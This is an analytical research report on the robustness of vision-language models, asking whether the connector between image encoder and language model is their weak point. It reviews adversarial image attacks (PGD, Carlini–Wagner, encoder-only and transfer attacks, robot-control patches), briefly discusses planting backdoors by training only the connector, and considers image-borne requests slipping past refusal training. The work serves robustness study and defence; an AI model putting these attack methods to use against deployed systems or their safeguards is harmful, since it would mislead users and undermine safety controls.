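# Is the vision-to-language connector the weak point in multimodal model robustness?

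## The parts of a vision-language model and what "weak point" can mean

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use them to transcribe documents, explain charts, answer questions about photographs and operate software from screenshots. Most have three parts. A vision encoder, usually trained separately on captioned images, turns the picture into a list of vectors, one for each small square patch. A language model writes the answer. The connector, also called a projector or an adapter, sits between them and maps the encoder's vectors into the space of the language model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at its input.

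The connector is normally the newest part and often the smallest. *MM-LLMs* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 126 multimodal models, reports that developers train around 2% of the total parameters, mostly in modules of this kind. Because the connector is small, added late and carries everything the language model receives about the image, one might suspect that it breaks first. That suspicion combines several claims, each of which needs its own test.

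### One image, step by step

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a good example and a frequent target in robustness research. It scales the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and it outputs 1,024 numbers per patch. The connector converts each patch's 1,024 numbers into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size of a word embedding in the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. These 576 vectors, called visual tokens, join the embedded words of the question in one sequence, which the language model continues with an answer.

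In a formula, simplified from the one that Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, give for models of this type:

y = LM([C(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question, E the encoder, C the connector and emb the language model's table of word embeddings. The semicolon joins two sequences end to end. E(x) has shape 576 × 1,024, and C(E(x)) has shape 576 × 4,096.

In the formula, each text token's vector is looked up in a table, so there are only finitely many possible vectors. Visual tokens are a continuous function of the pixels and need not match the vector for any word. An attacker who can adjust the pixels can therefore change the language model's input in small steps, which is not possible by changing the text.

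### How light is a "lightweight" connector?

The first LLaVA had about the simplest connector possible. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, multiplied each patch vector by one trained matrix. For LLaVA-1.5 the same group put a two-layer perceptron (MLP) in its place: a matrix, a simple nonlinear function, a second matrix. As Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, report, the swap raised the score on the perception benchmark MME from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2, a modest gain. The two matrices hold 1,024 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, about 21 million in all. The MLP treats every patch separately, so at this step a disturbance in one patch vector reaches one visual token and no other. (The encoder has already mixed the patches by then.)

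Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL uses a patch merger. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the merger concatenates the vectors of four neighbouring patches and passes the result through a two-layer MLP. In the 7B model, four vectors of 1,280 numbers each become one visual token of 3,584 numbers, so 576 patches would yield 144 tokens. Gemma 3, Google's open model, has an even simpler connector. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as averaging 4,096 patch vectors down to 256 and applying a single linear layer.

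*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a different kind of connector, the Q-Former, which is a small transformer with 32 trained query vectors. The queries exchange information with one another and, in every other block, draw on the encoder's output through cross-attention, which gives each query a weighted mixture of all the patch vectors. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors whatever the size of the image, and a linear layer then projects them into the language model's input space. It is meant to be an "information bottleneck" that keeps what is relevant to the text and drops the rest. In InstructBLIP, a later model with the same design, the queries also draw on the user's question, so the visual tokens for an image change with the question.

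A perceiver resampler also uses a fixed set of trained queries. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to vision-language models. Flamingo's resampler produces 64 output vectors, which feed cross-attention layers inside the language model instead of joining the input sequence. Idefics2 later used a resampler whose outputs do join the input sequence, as in LLaVA. It reduces 729 vectors to 64 (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024, *What matters when building vision-language models?*).

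| Model | Connector | Vectors in and out | Connector parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | two-layer MLP | 576 → 576 | 21 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | patch merger | 576 → 144 | 45 million |
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 257 → 32 | 188 million |
| Idefics2 | perceiver resampler | 729 → 64 | 743 million |

The largest connector here has about 35 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the one in Idefics2 is larger than that model's encoder, which has roughly 400 million. Connector size relative to the language model varies even more. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined a 400-million-parameter encoder to the 743-billion-parameter language model GLM-5.2 through an MLP of 50 million parameters, less than a hundredth of one percent of the whole. An argument that starts from a small connector therefore applies to the GLM-5.2 system but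 hardly at all to Idefics2.

In the security literature, a connector's output length matters more than its parameter count. *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls a connector compressed if it emits a small fixed number of vectors, and uncompressed if its output grows in proportion to the number of patches. By this definition, the Q-Former and the resampler are compressed, and the MLP and the patch merger are uncompressed. *Lost in Embeddings* classifies the patch merger as "compressing" because it shortens the sequence, so the two papers classify Qwen2.5-VL's connector differently. The rest of this report uses the definition from Zhang, Xie and colleagues.

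Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLaVA-UHD v4*, name query-based resamplers and merging MLPs as the two dominant families of connector in current models. The MLP won all five of their matched comparisons. Its lead ranged from 6.9 points at fourfold reduction to 0.4 at sixteenfold reduction with the most training data. Two years earlier, Laurençon and colleagues had found the opposite, a gain of 8.5 points from adding a resampler, but they froze the encoder and language model, and the resampler added most of the trainable parameters. The matched comparisons are therefore more reliable. A weakness peculiar to Q-Formers would be little evidence about the many newer models that use MLPs.

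Newer designs can also have more than one connector. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes extra mergers that take features from three depths of the encoder and add them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three versions of this multi-layer scheme across nine released models. An attack or repair that targets only the main merger would miss the other paths into the language model.

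### What trains when

The developers train LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they freeze the encoder and the language model, leaving their weights unchanged, and train only the connector, using 558,000 captioned images for LLaVA-1.5. The language model's error in predicting each caption passes back through its frozen layers to adjust the connector. In the second stage, they train the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions with images and answers. The encoder stays frozen in both stages, as *Imp* (2024) also reports for LLaVA-1.5.

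LLaVA-1.5's image encoder has the same weights as the CLIP encoder that anyone can download, so an attacker can compute gradients through the first of the model's three parts without access to LLaVA-1.5 itself.

BLIP-2 keeps the encoder and language model frozen throughout training. Its Q-Former is trained in two stages, first with only the encoder, learning to match images with texts and to generate text from images, and then with the language model attached. Other developers freeze less. Qwen2.5-VL's team trained the encoder first, then all parts together, and froze the encoder again for the final tuning on instructions and preferences. Qwen3-VL's first stage updated only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, before training continued with every part unfrozen on roughly two trillion tokens. *V-GIFT* (2026) still describes the two-stage pipeline as the common one, but notes that some recent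 models train everything in the second stage. In those models, the encoder no longer matches any public original, and it is harder to attribute a failure to one part because all three have adapted to one another.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An attacker of a vision-language model starts with a clean image and searches for a nearly identical one that makes the model give a wrong or harmful answer. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255 each value can change by up to 8, about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice.

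The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss L, a number that rises as the attack succeeds, and repeats one update:

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L))

The gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss. Each step moves the image a small amount α in that direction, and the projection Π then clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε. Zhang, Xie and colleagues take 20 steps of 2/255 with ε set to 8/255. They also use the Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises the total size of the change instead of setting a hard limit, so the two methods' results are not for the same limit on the change.

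The main kinds of attack differ in their choice of L. A feature attack pushes an internal representation away from its clean value without using the answer. Its loss is the mean squared difference between E(x′) and E(x) at the encoder, or between C(E(x′)) and C(E(x)) at the connector. Both losses have zero gradient at the clean image, so the search starts from the image plus a little random noise. An end-to-end attack makes the correct text answer less probable, or an answer of the attacker's choosing more probable, and needs gradients through the whole model. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another whose weights the attacker does not have. A frozen public encoder creates an intermediate case, in which the attacker has an exact copy of the encoder but must guess or train a stand-in for the connector.

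All of these give a lower bound on the possible damage. If 20 steps of PGD fail, a longer search or a better loss may succeed, and a model that withstands a feature attack may still be vulnerable to an end-to-end one.

### Five claims inside one phrase

Calling the connector the weak point can mean that it amplifies disturbances, that wrong answers form there, that it is the easiest place to plant bad behaviour, that it is the best place for a repair, or that safety training stops carrying over there. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a connector might pass disturbances through unchanged and still be the easiest part to tamper with.

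Amplification is the most measurable of them. For the first LLaVA's single matrix W there is an exact bound: a change δ in a patch vector v becomes Wδ, whose length is at most the largest singular value of W times the length of δ. In general one can compare relative changes before and after:

gain = (‖C(v′) − C(v)‖ / ‖C(v)‖) ÷ (‖v′ − v‖ / ‖v‖)

A gain well above 1 for attacked images, and above the gain for random noise of equal size, would support the claim. A gain near or below 1 would count against it. But distances can mislead, since the language model may be insensitive to the direction of a large change. Zhang, Xie and colleagues therefore measure the effect on the model's answers. They run the feature attack once at the encoder and once at the connector, with the same settings, and treat the connector as an added vulnerability if the attack there does more harm. But that attack may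 do more harm simply because a loss computed closer to the answer guides the search better. An attack at the language model's third layer might do even more harm for the same reason, which would not show that the third layer is weak. The comparison needs to include such an attack to test this explanation.

Suppose a perturbed photograph of a cat makes the model answer "dog". If the error arises in the connector, a simple classifier should still find "cat" in the encoder's vectors but find "dog" in the visual tokens. Finding "dog" in the encoder's vectors would rule out the connector as the source, and so would finding "cat" in the visual tokens when the language model still answers "dog". Putting all the clean visual tokens back into the attacked run can't locate the error. In LLaVA this always restores the clean answer, because the language model has no other route to the image, and putting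 back the clean encoder vectors works just as well. Locating the error requires swapping only some of the vectors or tokens, or taking readings at every stage. On clean images, Lee and colleagues found that a linear classifier on the connector's output separated object from background with a score of 0.96 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), and that all 78 layers of the language model added at most 0.03. The concept is therefore present in the connector's output, but showing whether it was already in the encoder's output requires a separate measurement.

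Planting bad behaviour means tampering with the model's weights and doesn't require a perturbed image. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, trained into the model, that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a small pattern in a corner. The claim that the connector is the easiest place to plant one predicts that training only the connector can produce a reliable backdoor, with normal answers on clean images, using less data or computing than the same result would take in the encoder or the language model. Success in the connector, without that comparison, would show only that the attack is possible. Lee and colleagues came across a similar but harmless effect. They trained only the connector, on answers with an empty reasoning section, and the frozen language model largely stopped reasoning before it answered. Reinforcement learning, again on the connector alone, brought the reasoning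 back. Evidently, training the connector's 50 million parameters can change how a language model with 743 billion behaves, even in ways unrelated to vision.

To find the best part to repair, the natural test is to apply adversarial training, in which the developer trains on inputs perturbed to be as harmful as possible, to one part at a time with equal effort. The connector is the best part to repair if hardening it improves accuracy under attack more than hardening the encoder or the language model does, for the same loss of ordinary accuracy, and if the improvement survives attacks designed with the defence in mind. No amount of training can enable the connector to tell a perturbed image of a cat from a clean image of a dog if the encoder produces the same vectors for both.

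The last claim concerns refusals. Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, mostly with requests in text, but a request can also arrive as a picture of words or as speech. Visual tokens start out far from text. In GLM-5.2 with its added connector, the cosine between the average image vector and the average text vector is 0.02 at the input and rises to 0.91 by layer 77. A refusal that depends on early layers might therefore never trigger. The claim requires a drop in refusals when the same request moves from text to image, but that drop is far from sufficient evidence, because the model may have misread the picture. Stronger support would come from a model that demonstrably reads the request, complies, and refuses again after only the connector is retrained. A rival explanation is that stage two of training weakens refusals by changing the language model's own weights.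 If refusals of plain text requests also weaken after stage two, the loss is at least partly in the language model.

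## Attacking the encoder and the connector separately

The gain defined earlier, or amplification ratio, is the relative change after the connector divided by the relative change before it. It tests for amplification directly, while Zhang and colleagues' paired attacks infer it from the damage to the model's answers. The two methods can disagree, as a toy connector with two inputs and two outputs shows.

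### The amplification ratio

Suppose the connector is the matrix diag(4, 0.5), which multiplies the x-coordinate by 4 and halves the y-coordinate. The clean vector (1, 1) has length 1.414, and the connector turns it into (4, 0.5), which has length 4.031. Now add 0.1 to one coordinate at a time:

change along x: (0.4 / 4.031) ÷ (0.1 / 1.414) ≈ 1.40

change along y: (0.05 / 4.031) ÷ (0.1 / 1.414) ≈ 0.18

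The same connector magnifies one disturbance and nearly erases another of the same size. For this input, the root-mean-square ratio over all directions is exactly 1, which is the random-noise baseline to compare with the 1.40.

The ratio also depends on the clean vector. Starting from (0, 1), the same 0.1 change along x gives a ratio of 8, because the clean output is only 0.5 long and the output changes by 0.4. No combination of input and disturbance can give a ratio above 8, which is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. Photographs may never produce vectors like (0, 1), so this bound is of little use for predicting their ratios, and a tester has to measure the ratio on real images under real attacks.

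### Two attacks on the same images

Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 image-question pairs from VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, scored from 0 to 100. They attacked each image at the encoder and at the connector with the feature losses described earlier, first using PGD with a budget of 8/255 and then the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and the results varied little.

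The targets were two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, which has an MLP connector, and four versions of InstructBLIP, which has a Q-Former. The InstructBLIP versions have the same connector design and, apart from a normalisation layer, the same encoder, but their language models differ. Two use FlanT5, a Google model that encodes its input before generating text, and two use Vicuna.

| Model | Clean | PGD on encoder | PGD on connector | CW on encoder | CW on connector |
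|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.31 | 69.30 | 71.21 | 65.79 | 67.53 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.56 | 70.55 | 72.91 | 67.23 | 69.89 |
| InstructBLIP FlanT5-XL | 72.43 | 43.51 | 34.15 | 41.02 | 15.85 |
| InstructBLIP FlanT5-XXL | 71.86 | 43.57 | 31.01 | 41.50 | 11.52 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 75.53 | 44.94 | 41.48 | 43.58 | 40.17 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-13B | 68.22 | 42.02 | 36.96 | 39.95 | 33.95 |

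For LLaVA-1.5-7B under PGD, the score falls from 77.31 to 69.30 when the attack targets the encoder and only to 71.21 when it targets the connector. The encoder attack also lowers scores more for the larger LLaVA under PGD and for both models under CW. For InstructBLIP, the connector attack lowers the score more in every case. The most extreme case is the FlanT5-XXL version under CW, where the score falls from 71.86 to 41.50 with the encoder loss and to 11.52 with the connector loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only compressed connectors add a vulnerability of their own, and recommend uncompressed connectors wherever security matters.

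In the encoder columns, PGD lowers LLaVA's score by 8 points and InstructBLIP's by between 26 and 31. Most of the difference between the two families under PGD therefore appears even when the attack targets only the encoder. InstructBLIP's encoder may be easier to disturb, or its Q-Former may handle the disturbed encoder's output badly, since an image made with the encoder loss still has to pass through the connector. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

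### Attacking through a stand-in connector

The results above assume the attacker has the target's connector weights. Zhang and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who has the public encoder but knows only the connector's type.

They took some substitutes from related models, using the Q-Formers from the two Vicuna versions of InstructBLIP against its other versions, and the MLPs from LLaVA-1.5 against four LLaVA-1.6 models. They trained others themselves. For the Q-Formers, they followed BLIP-2's two-stage procedure on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, with OPT language models, which none of the targets use.

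Attacks using borrowed Q-Formers lowered scores by 1 to 6 points more than the encoder attack on every InstructBLIP version. A single Q-Former trained in-house lowered the average PGD score from 43.51 to 40.37, and three used together lowered it to 38.19. On LLaVA-1.6, attacks using substitute MLPs did less harm than the encoder attack in all 32 comparisons. These comparisons may slightly understate the effect of attacking the connector, because *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) describes LLaVA-1.6's encoder as fine-tuned. An MLP borrowed from LLaVA-1.5 was trained on the original encoder's vectors, which differ slightly.

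The attack using a Q-Former trained in-house also cut the Vicuna-7B version's accuracy on ImageNet, a test of naming objects in photographs, from 81.0 to 14.9. There is no encoder-only score to compare this with, so the drop shows how fragile the whole model is but not how much the connector contributes.

A CW attack computed on a Q-Former borrowed from the Vicuna-7B version lowers FlanT5-XXL's score to 35.38, while one computed on XXL's own Q-Former lowers it to 11.52. The collapse therefore depends on XXL's particular weights. An attacker who knows only that the target has a Q-Former does modestly better than by attacking the encoder.

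Against the Vicuna-7B version, attacks using the Q-Former from the 13B version did more harm than attacks using the target's own, leaving a score of 39.76 instead of 41.48 under PGD. The order was the same under CW. If distance at the connector's output were a good measure of harm, the target's own Q-Former should have produced the stronger attack.

### What a stronger connector attack proves

The 11.52 can't be attributed to the connector alone, because the attacker changes only pixels, and pixels reach the connector only through the encoder. Under PGD, the two searches choose from exactly the same set of images, and under CW they apply the same penalty for changing a pixel. Any image that ruins FlanT5-XXL was therefore also available to the encoder attack, but the encoder loss didn't lead the search to it.

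The toy connector shows why. Disturbances of 0.1 along x and 0.1 along y add the same amount to the encoder loss, but they add 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.05² = 0.0025 to the connector loss, a factor of 64 apart. An attacker using the connector loss therefore concentrates on disturbances that survive the connector, while one using the encoder loss uses much of the disturbance budget on ones that the connector shrinks. The connector loss works better for the attacker here even though the toy connector's average ratio is 1.

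In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use Prismatic-7B as their source model, which joins the outputs of two encoders and passes them through one connector. They measure the disruption after the connector because an attack on the encoders' outputs can waste effort on directions that the connector removes or weakens.

So the extra harm from a connector attack measures how much an attacker gains from having the connector's weights, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to publish them. It is weaker evidence that the connector amplifies anything. A comparison attack inside the language model could have strengthened that evidence, but Zhang and colleagues did not run one.

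### Is compression to blame?

A Q-Former passes 32 tokens to the language model, while LLaVA's MLP passes 576. Fewer tokens may give an attacker less to corrupt. Zhang and colleagues tested this by averaging LLaVA's tokens in 2-by-2 blocks, which leaves 144, and in 4-by-4 blocks, which leaves 36. With 36 tokens, the clean score drops to 73.09. PGD on the encoder lowers it to 66.72 and PGD on the connector to 67.30, so the connector attack is still weaker. The encoder attack lowers the score by 6.4 points, compared with 8.0 with all 576 tokens. CW is also stronger on the encoder (61.97) than on the connector (64.12).

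That is a good control for the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the vulnerability to the architecture of compressed connectors, but their own results are evidence against this. All four InstructBLIP versions have the same Q-Former design. Under CW, the connector attack does 25 and 30 points more damage than the encoder attack in the FlanT5 versions, but only 3 and 6 points more in the Vicuna versions. Under PGD, the gaps are 9 and 13 points for FlanT5 and 3 and 5 for Vicuna. A design that all four models share can't explain such a large difference between them.

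One possible explanation is the second stage of training, which fits each Q-Former to a particular language model (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*). A Q-Former fitted to FlanT5 may end up with more fragile outputs than one fitted to Vicuna. Or the Q-Formers may be equally fragile, and FlanT5 may handle disturbed tokens worse. The amplification ratio would help to distinguish these explanations. If it is much higher in the FlanT5 versions, the Q-Former's weights are the more likely cause. If it is about the same in all four versions, the language model is. Zhang and colleagues compare task scores, which can't show which explanation is right.

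The comparison between LLaVA and InstructBLIP has further problems:

- The encoders differ. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 and InstructBLIP uses the larger ViT-g/14 from EVA-CLIP. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) handles the encoder more carefully, comparing four encoders attached to the same Vicuna-7B under attacks at 8/255. A comparison of connectors needs the same care in the other direction, with the encoder held fixed.
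- So do the training data and the training procedure. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness* finds no loss of performance across the connector of Qwen2-VL, whose encoder was trained together with the language model, so a connector's behaviour depends on more than its design.
- InstructBLIP's Q-Former reads the question. Its connector loss therefore measures disturbance in features chosen for that question, while LLaVA's connector loss covers the whole image whatever the question is. Some of InstructBLIP's extra damage may come from this additional information.

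None of this clears the Q-Former. There is a plausible way for its design to hurt, which the pooling control doesn't touch. Leaving out fixed matrices, a query's output is a weighted sum of patch vectors, Σ aᵢvᵢ, and a small disturbance changes it by roughly

Σ aᵢ Δvᵢ + Σ Δaᵢ vᵢ

The left-hand sum is the disturbance in the patches. The right-hand sum comes from a shift in the weights as the query starts attending to different patches. With block averaging, the weights are constants, so the right-hand sum is zero. In a Q-Former, the weights depend on the patch vectors, so an attacker can exploit both sums.

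Evidence that selection can be fragile comes from a different setting. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one above) studied methods that speed up a finished model by discarding the less important visual tokens inside the language model. They added random noise limited to 16/255 or 32/255 to images and tested LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL while keeping between 10% and 100% of the tokens. The noise reduced accuracy more when the models kept fewer tokens.

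As a control, they then gave the model the noisy image but made it keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean image. Performance came back close to the clean level, so most of the content had survived the noise. The damage came from ranking the tokens wrongly and discarding the ones needed to answer the question.

Discarding tokens outright is harsher than a Q-Former's soft weighting, so this evidence doesn't settle the question for connectors. Pruning can also help, since *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) lists a defence that removes visually misaligned tokens as well as attacks that exploit pruning. Still, fixed averaging did not reduce LLaVA's robustness, whereas selection that depends on the image did. If compression is partly responsible, the cause is more likely to be how the connector chooses what to keep than how many tokens it emits. That would not explain the gap between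 FlanT5 and Vicuna, because the connector chooses in the same way for both.

A controlled test would compare an MLP, an MLP followed by averaging, and a Q-Former as connectors, each trained on the same data with the same encoder and language model. Repeating the test with a second language model would show how far the FlanT5 result generalizes.

### Surviving a feature attack is not robustness

LLaVA-1.5's loss of only 8 points does not show that the model is robust. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), an end-to-end attack at the same budget lowers its score on VQA v2 questions from 75.46 to 26.34.

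The toy connector can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the language model answers "cat" when the y-coordinate of the connector's output is above 0.46, and "dog" otherwise. The clean output is (4, 0.5), so the answer is "cat". A connector attack limited to a change of 0.1 adds it all to the input's x-coordinate, where the loss is 64 times larger, and produces (4.4, 0.5). This moves the output a long way but leaves its y-coordinate unchanged, so the answer is still "cat". An end-to-end attack subtracts 0.1 from the input's y-coordinate and produces (4, 0.45), which changes the answer to "dog". The disturbance that changes the answer has a ratio of 0.18, compared with 1.40 for the harmless one.

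Feature losses also don't account for the direction of a change. A squared difference is the same whether y rises or falls by a given amount, but only one of those changes makes the cat look like a dog. An end-to-end loss distinguishes them at every step. One remedy is to give the feature attack a target, as *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) does by pulling the encoder's output towards a chosen embedding.

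Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) compare attacks on newer models in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*. They ran each attack for 1,000 steps on 100 ImageNet images, with perturbation budgets between 0.002 and 0.005, or about 0.5/255 to 1.3/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They compared the descriptions before and after each attack using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences and equals 1 for identical texts. On Qwen2.5-VL at the largest budget, two attacks that maximise the change in intermediate features left scores of 0.43, while an end-to-end attack left a score of 0.22, about half that.

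But an attack that lowers the similarity between clean and attacked features at every block of the encoder and the language model reached 0.20. Feature attacks can evidently match end-to-end ones if their loss function covers the right parts of the model. LLaVA's small drops in performance under Zhang and colleagues' two attacks may therefore reflect the attacks' loss functions as much as LLaVA itself.

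### Tests on newer connectors

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP are 2023 models. Several relevant experiments from 2026 use newer models, but none repeats the paired attack on encoder and connector with everything else held fixed.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues raise a problem for the amplification ratio itself. Every linear layer stretches some directions and shrinks others, as the toy connector does. In Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, their block-by-block attack shifted features towards the directions that certain layers shrink most, although no term in its loss encouraged this. This suggests that the attack exploits the shrunk directions, whereas one would expect it to exploit the stretched ones. The shift appeared in the layers' MLPs and not in their attention.

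An attack aimed at those directions lowered Qwen2.5-VL's ROUGE-L score to 0.20 at the smallest budget, compared with 0.28 for the end-to-end attack. Steering towards the most stretched directions did little damage.

In the toy connector, this corresponds to moving the input from (1, 1) to (0.2, 1.4), which has the same length. The output's length falls by about three-quarters, from 4.03 to 1.06, yet the ratio is only 1.26, compared with 1.40 for a slight and possibly harmless stretch along x. A tester who looks only at the ratio would wrongly rank the stretch as more damaging. Reporting the output's length as well would catch this case. These experiments covered layers throughout the models, so they show a problem with the measure but not whether the connector is the weak point.

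*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports similar amounts of damage at the output of Qwen2.5-VL's connector, the merger, for images that fool the model and images that don't. This suggests that something after the merger determines whether the model is fooled.

Pang and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that uncompressed connectors add no vulnerability. They attacked OpenVLA and UniVLA, two models that control robots, with a patch covering 5% of the camera image. They computed the patch using only Prismatic-7B, the public model on which both are based. Its connector turns 256 image-patch vectors into 256 tokens. OpenVLA completes 68.75% of its simulated tasks without an attack and 48.98% with a patch of random noise. An existing attack on the encoder's output lowered the completion rate to 46.20%, and their attack on the connector's output lowered it to 35.50%. The gap between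 the two attacks was the same size on UniVLA.

The two attacks differ in their losses as well as in where they act, because Pang and colleagues added a term that the older attack lacks. The result therefore doesn't contradict the LLaVA scores outright, but it shows that targeting an uncompressed connector can be effective. They also tried a loss at the language model's layer 12, but success fell only to 41.40%, which they attribute to the longer and noisier path that gradients take back to the patch. A loss closer to the answer therefore doesn't always guide an attack better. This slightly weakens the suspicion that connector attacks do better merely because they act later in the model, though the layer-12 loss also differs in form from the others.

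Direct measurements of amplification are rarer. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, measured it for robot models by dividing the change in the robot's action by the size of the change in the pixels. This ratio covers the whole model, and they leave the share of each stage to future work. Their most useful result suggests that multiplying together the worst case for each stage gives a loose upper bound on a model's amplification. RD-VLA, one of their models, applies the same reasoning step up to 12 times. If the worst cases compounded, going from 8 steps to 12 should have doubled the amplification, but it only rose from 48.70 to 48.96.

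The worst-case amplification across several stages is usually smaller than the product of each stage's worst case, because the direction that one stage stretches most is rarely the direction that the next stage stretches most. For the same reason, a large worst-case factor calculated from a connector's weights alone would not show that the connector amplifies the attacks that reach it.

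## Attacks built without the target's connector

Zhang and colleagues' encoder attack, which requires no knowledge of the connector, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VQA v2 by only 8 points. Other attacks through the same encoder do far more damage, some nearly as much as attacks that use the whole model.

### The encoder alone is often enough

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B using only the image and the model's CLIP encoder, without the question, the correct answer or the connector's weights. They compared the damage with that of two end-to-end attacks: APGD (a self-tuning version of PGD) and an ensemble of several attacks. The captioning scores in the table are CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. TextVQA is a set of questions about text in photographs.

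| Attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Parts used | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 |
| APGD | whole model | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| ensemble | whole model | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| VEAttack | encoder | 5.5 | 4.5 | 9.4 |

CIDEr can't fall below zero, so full knowledge of the model could have gained the attacker at most another 5.5 points on COCO. Ignorance costs more on TextVQA, where the ensemble reaches zero and the encoder attack stops at 9.4. (The end-to-end attacks ran on a subset of the images, so small differences mean little.)

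Much of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' 8 points probably comes from the loss. They used a squared difference, while Mei and colleagues minimised the cosine similarity between clean and attacked vectors, which changes the vectors' direction. With a budget of 4/255, half of Zhang and colleagues', the cosine loss lowers LLaVA's VQA v2 score from 74.5 to 38.4, while a Euclidean distance loss lowers it only to 53.6. Mei and colleagues suggest that a distance loss can mainly change a few dimensions to which the connector is insensitive, as in the toy connector. If so, Zhang and colleagues' finding that LLaVA's connector adds no vulnerability rests on a comparison between two weak attacks, and a better loss might change which attack does more damage.

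An attack's effect also depends on which of the encoder's outputs it targets. CLIP produces a summary vector for the whole image as well as patch vectors, but LLaVA's connector uses only the patch vectors. The COCO score is 25.5 after an attack on the summary vector and 7.1 after an attack on the patch vectors.

Mei and colleagues prove that a connector consisting of a single matrix, like the first LLaVA's, can't cancel such an attack if the matrix's smallest singular value, σ, is above zero. A change of length d in the encoder's output produces a change of length at least σd in the connector's output. In the toy connector σ is 0.5, so a change of length 0.1 produces one of at least 0.05.

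This guarantee fails for connectors that output fewer numbers than they take in. The merger in Qwen2.5-VL 7B turns each group of 5,120 numbers into 3,584, so for any image there are at least 1,536 independent directions per group in which a small change has almost no effect on the output. In principle, an encoder attack could fail because all the changes it makes lie in those directions.

Encoder attacks also work on models of this kind in practice. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. The untargeted version changed the meaning of the description in 93.7% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 99.8% for both Granite-Vision and FastVLM, and 93.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision. A small language model judged whether the meaning had changed. Without a comparison against random noise, it is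 unclear how many of these successes are just rewordings.

The targeted version, which tries to make the model describe a randomly chosen second image, is much harder. It succeeded in 41% of cases for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised the success rate to 25% for Qwen2.5-VL but left it at about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Measuring how close the attacked Phi images came to their targets at the encoder's output would help explain this. If they came close, the connector or the language model must have blocked the attack; otherwise, the encoder itself was hard to steer.

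Some of the models expose their image embeddings only through projection modules, so an attack on "the encoder" may sometimes have included part of the connector.

### The wrong encoder costs more than the wrong connector

The attacks above all use the target's own encoder. Mei and colleagues also computed attack images on LLaVA's CLIP encoder and tested them on models with different encoders. The COCO score of Qwen-VL, an earlier Qwen model, fell only from 138.5 to 131.4, and mPLUG-Owl2's fell from 132.3 to 126.3. The score of MiniGPT-4, which has a Q-Former, fell more, from 96.7 to 53.3. Images computed on an adversarially trained CLIP encoder transferred better, lowering Qwen-VL's score to 102.8.

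An attack built without the target's connector remains almost as effective if it uses the right encoder, at least when the aim is to ruin a caption. With the wrong encoder, it can lose nearly all its effectiveness at small perturbation budgets. A developer who hides the connector's weights but uses a public, frozen encoder therefore gets little protection from this kind of attack.

### Borrowed and stand-in connectors

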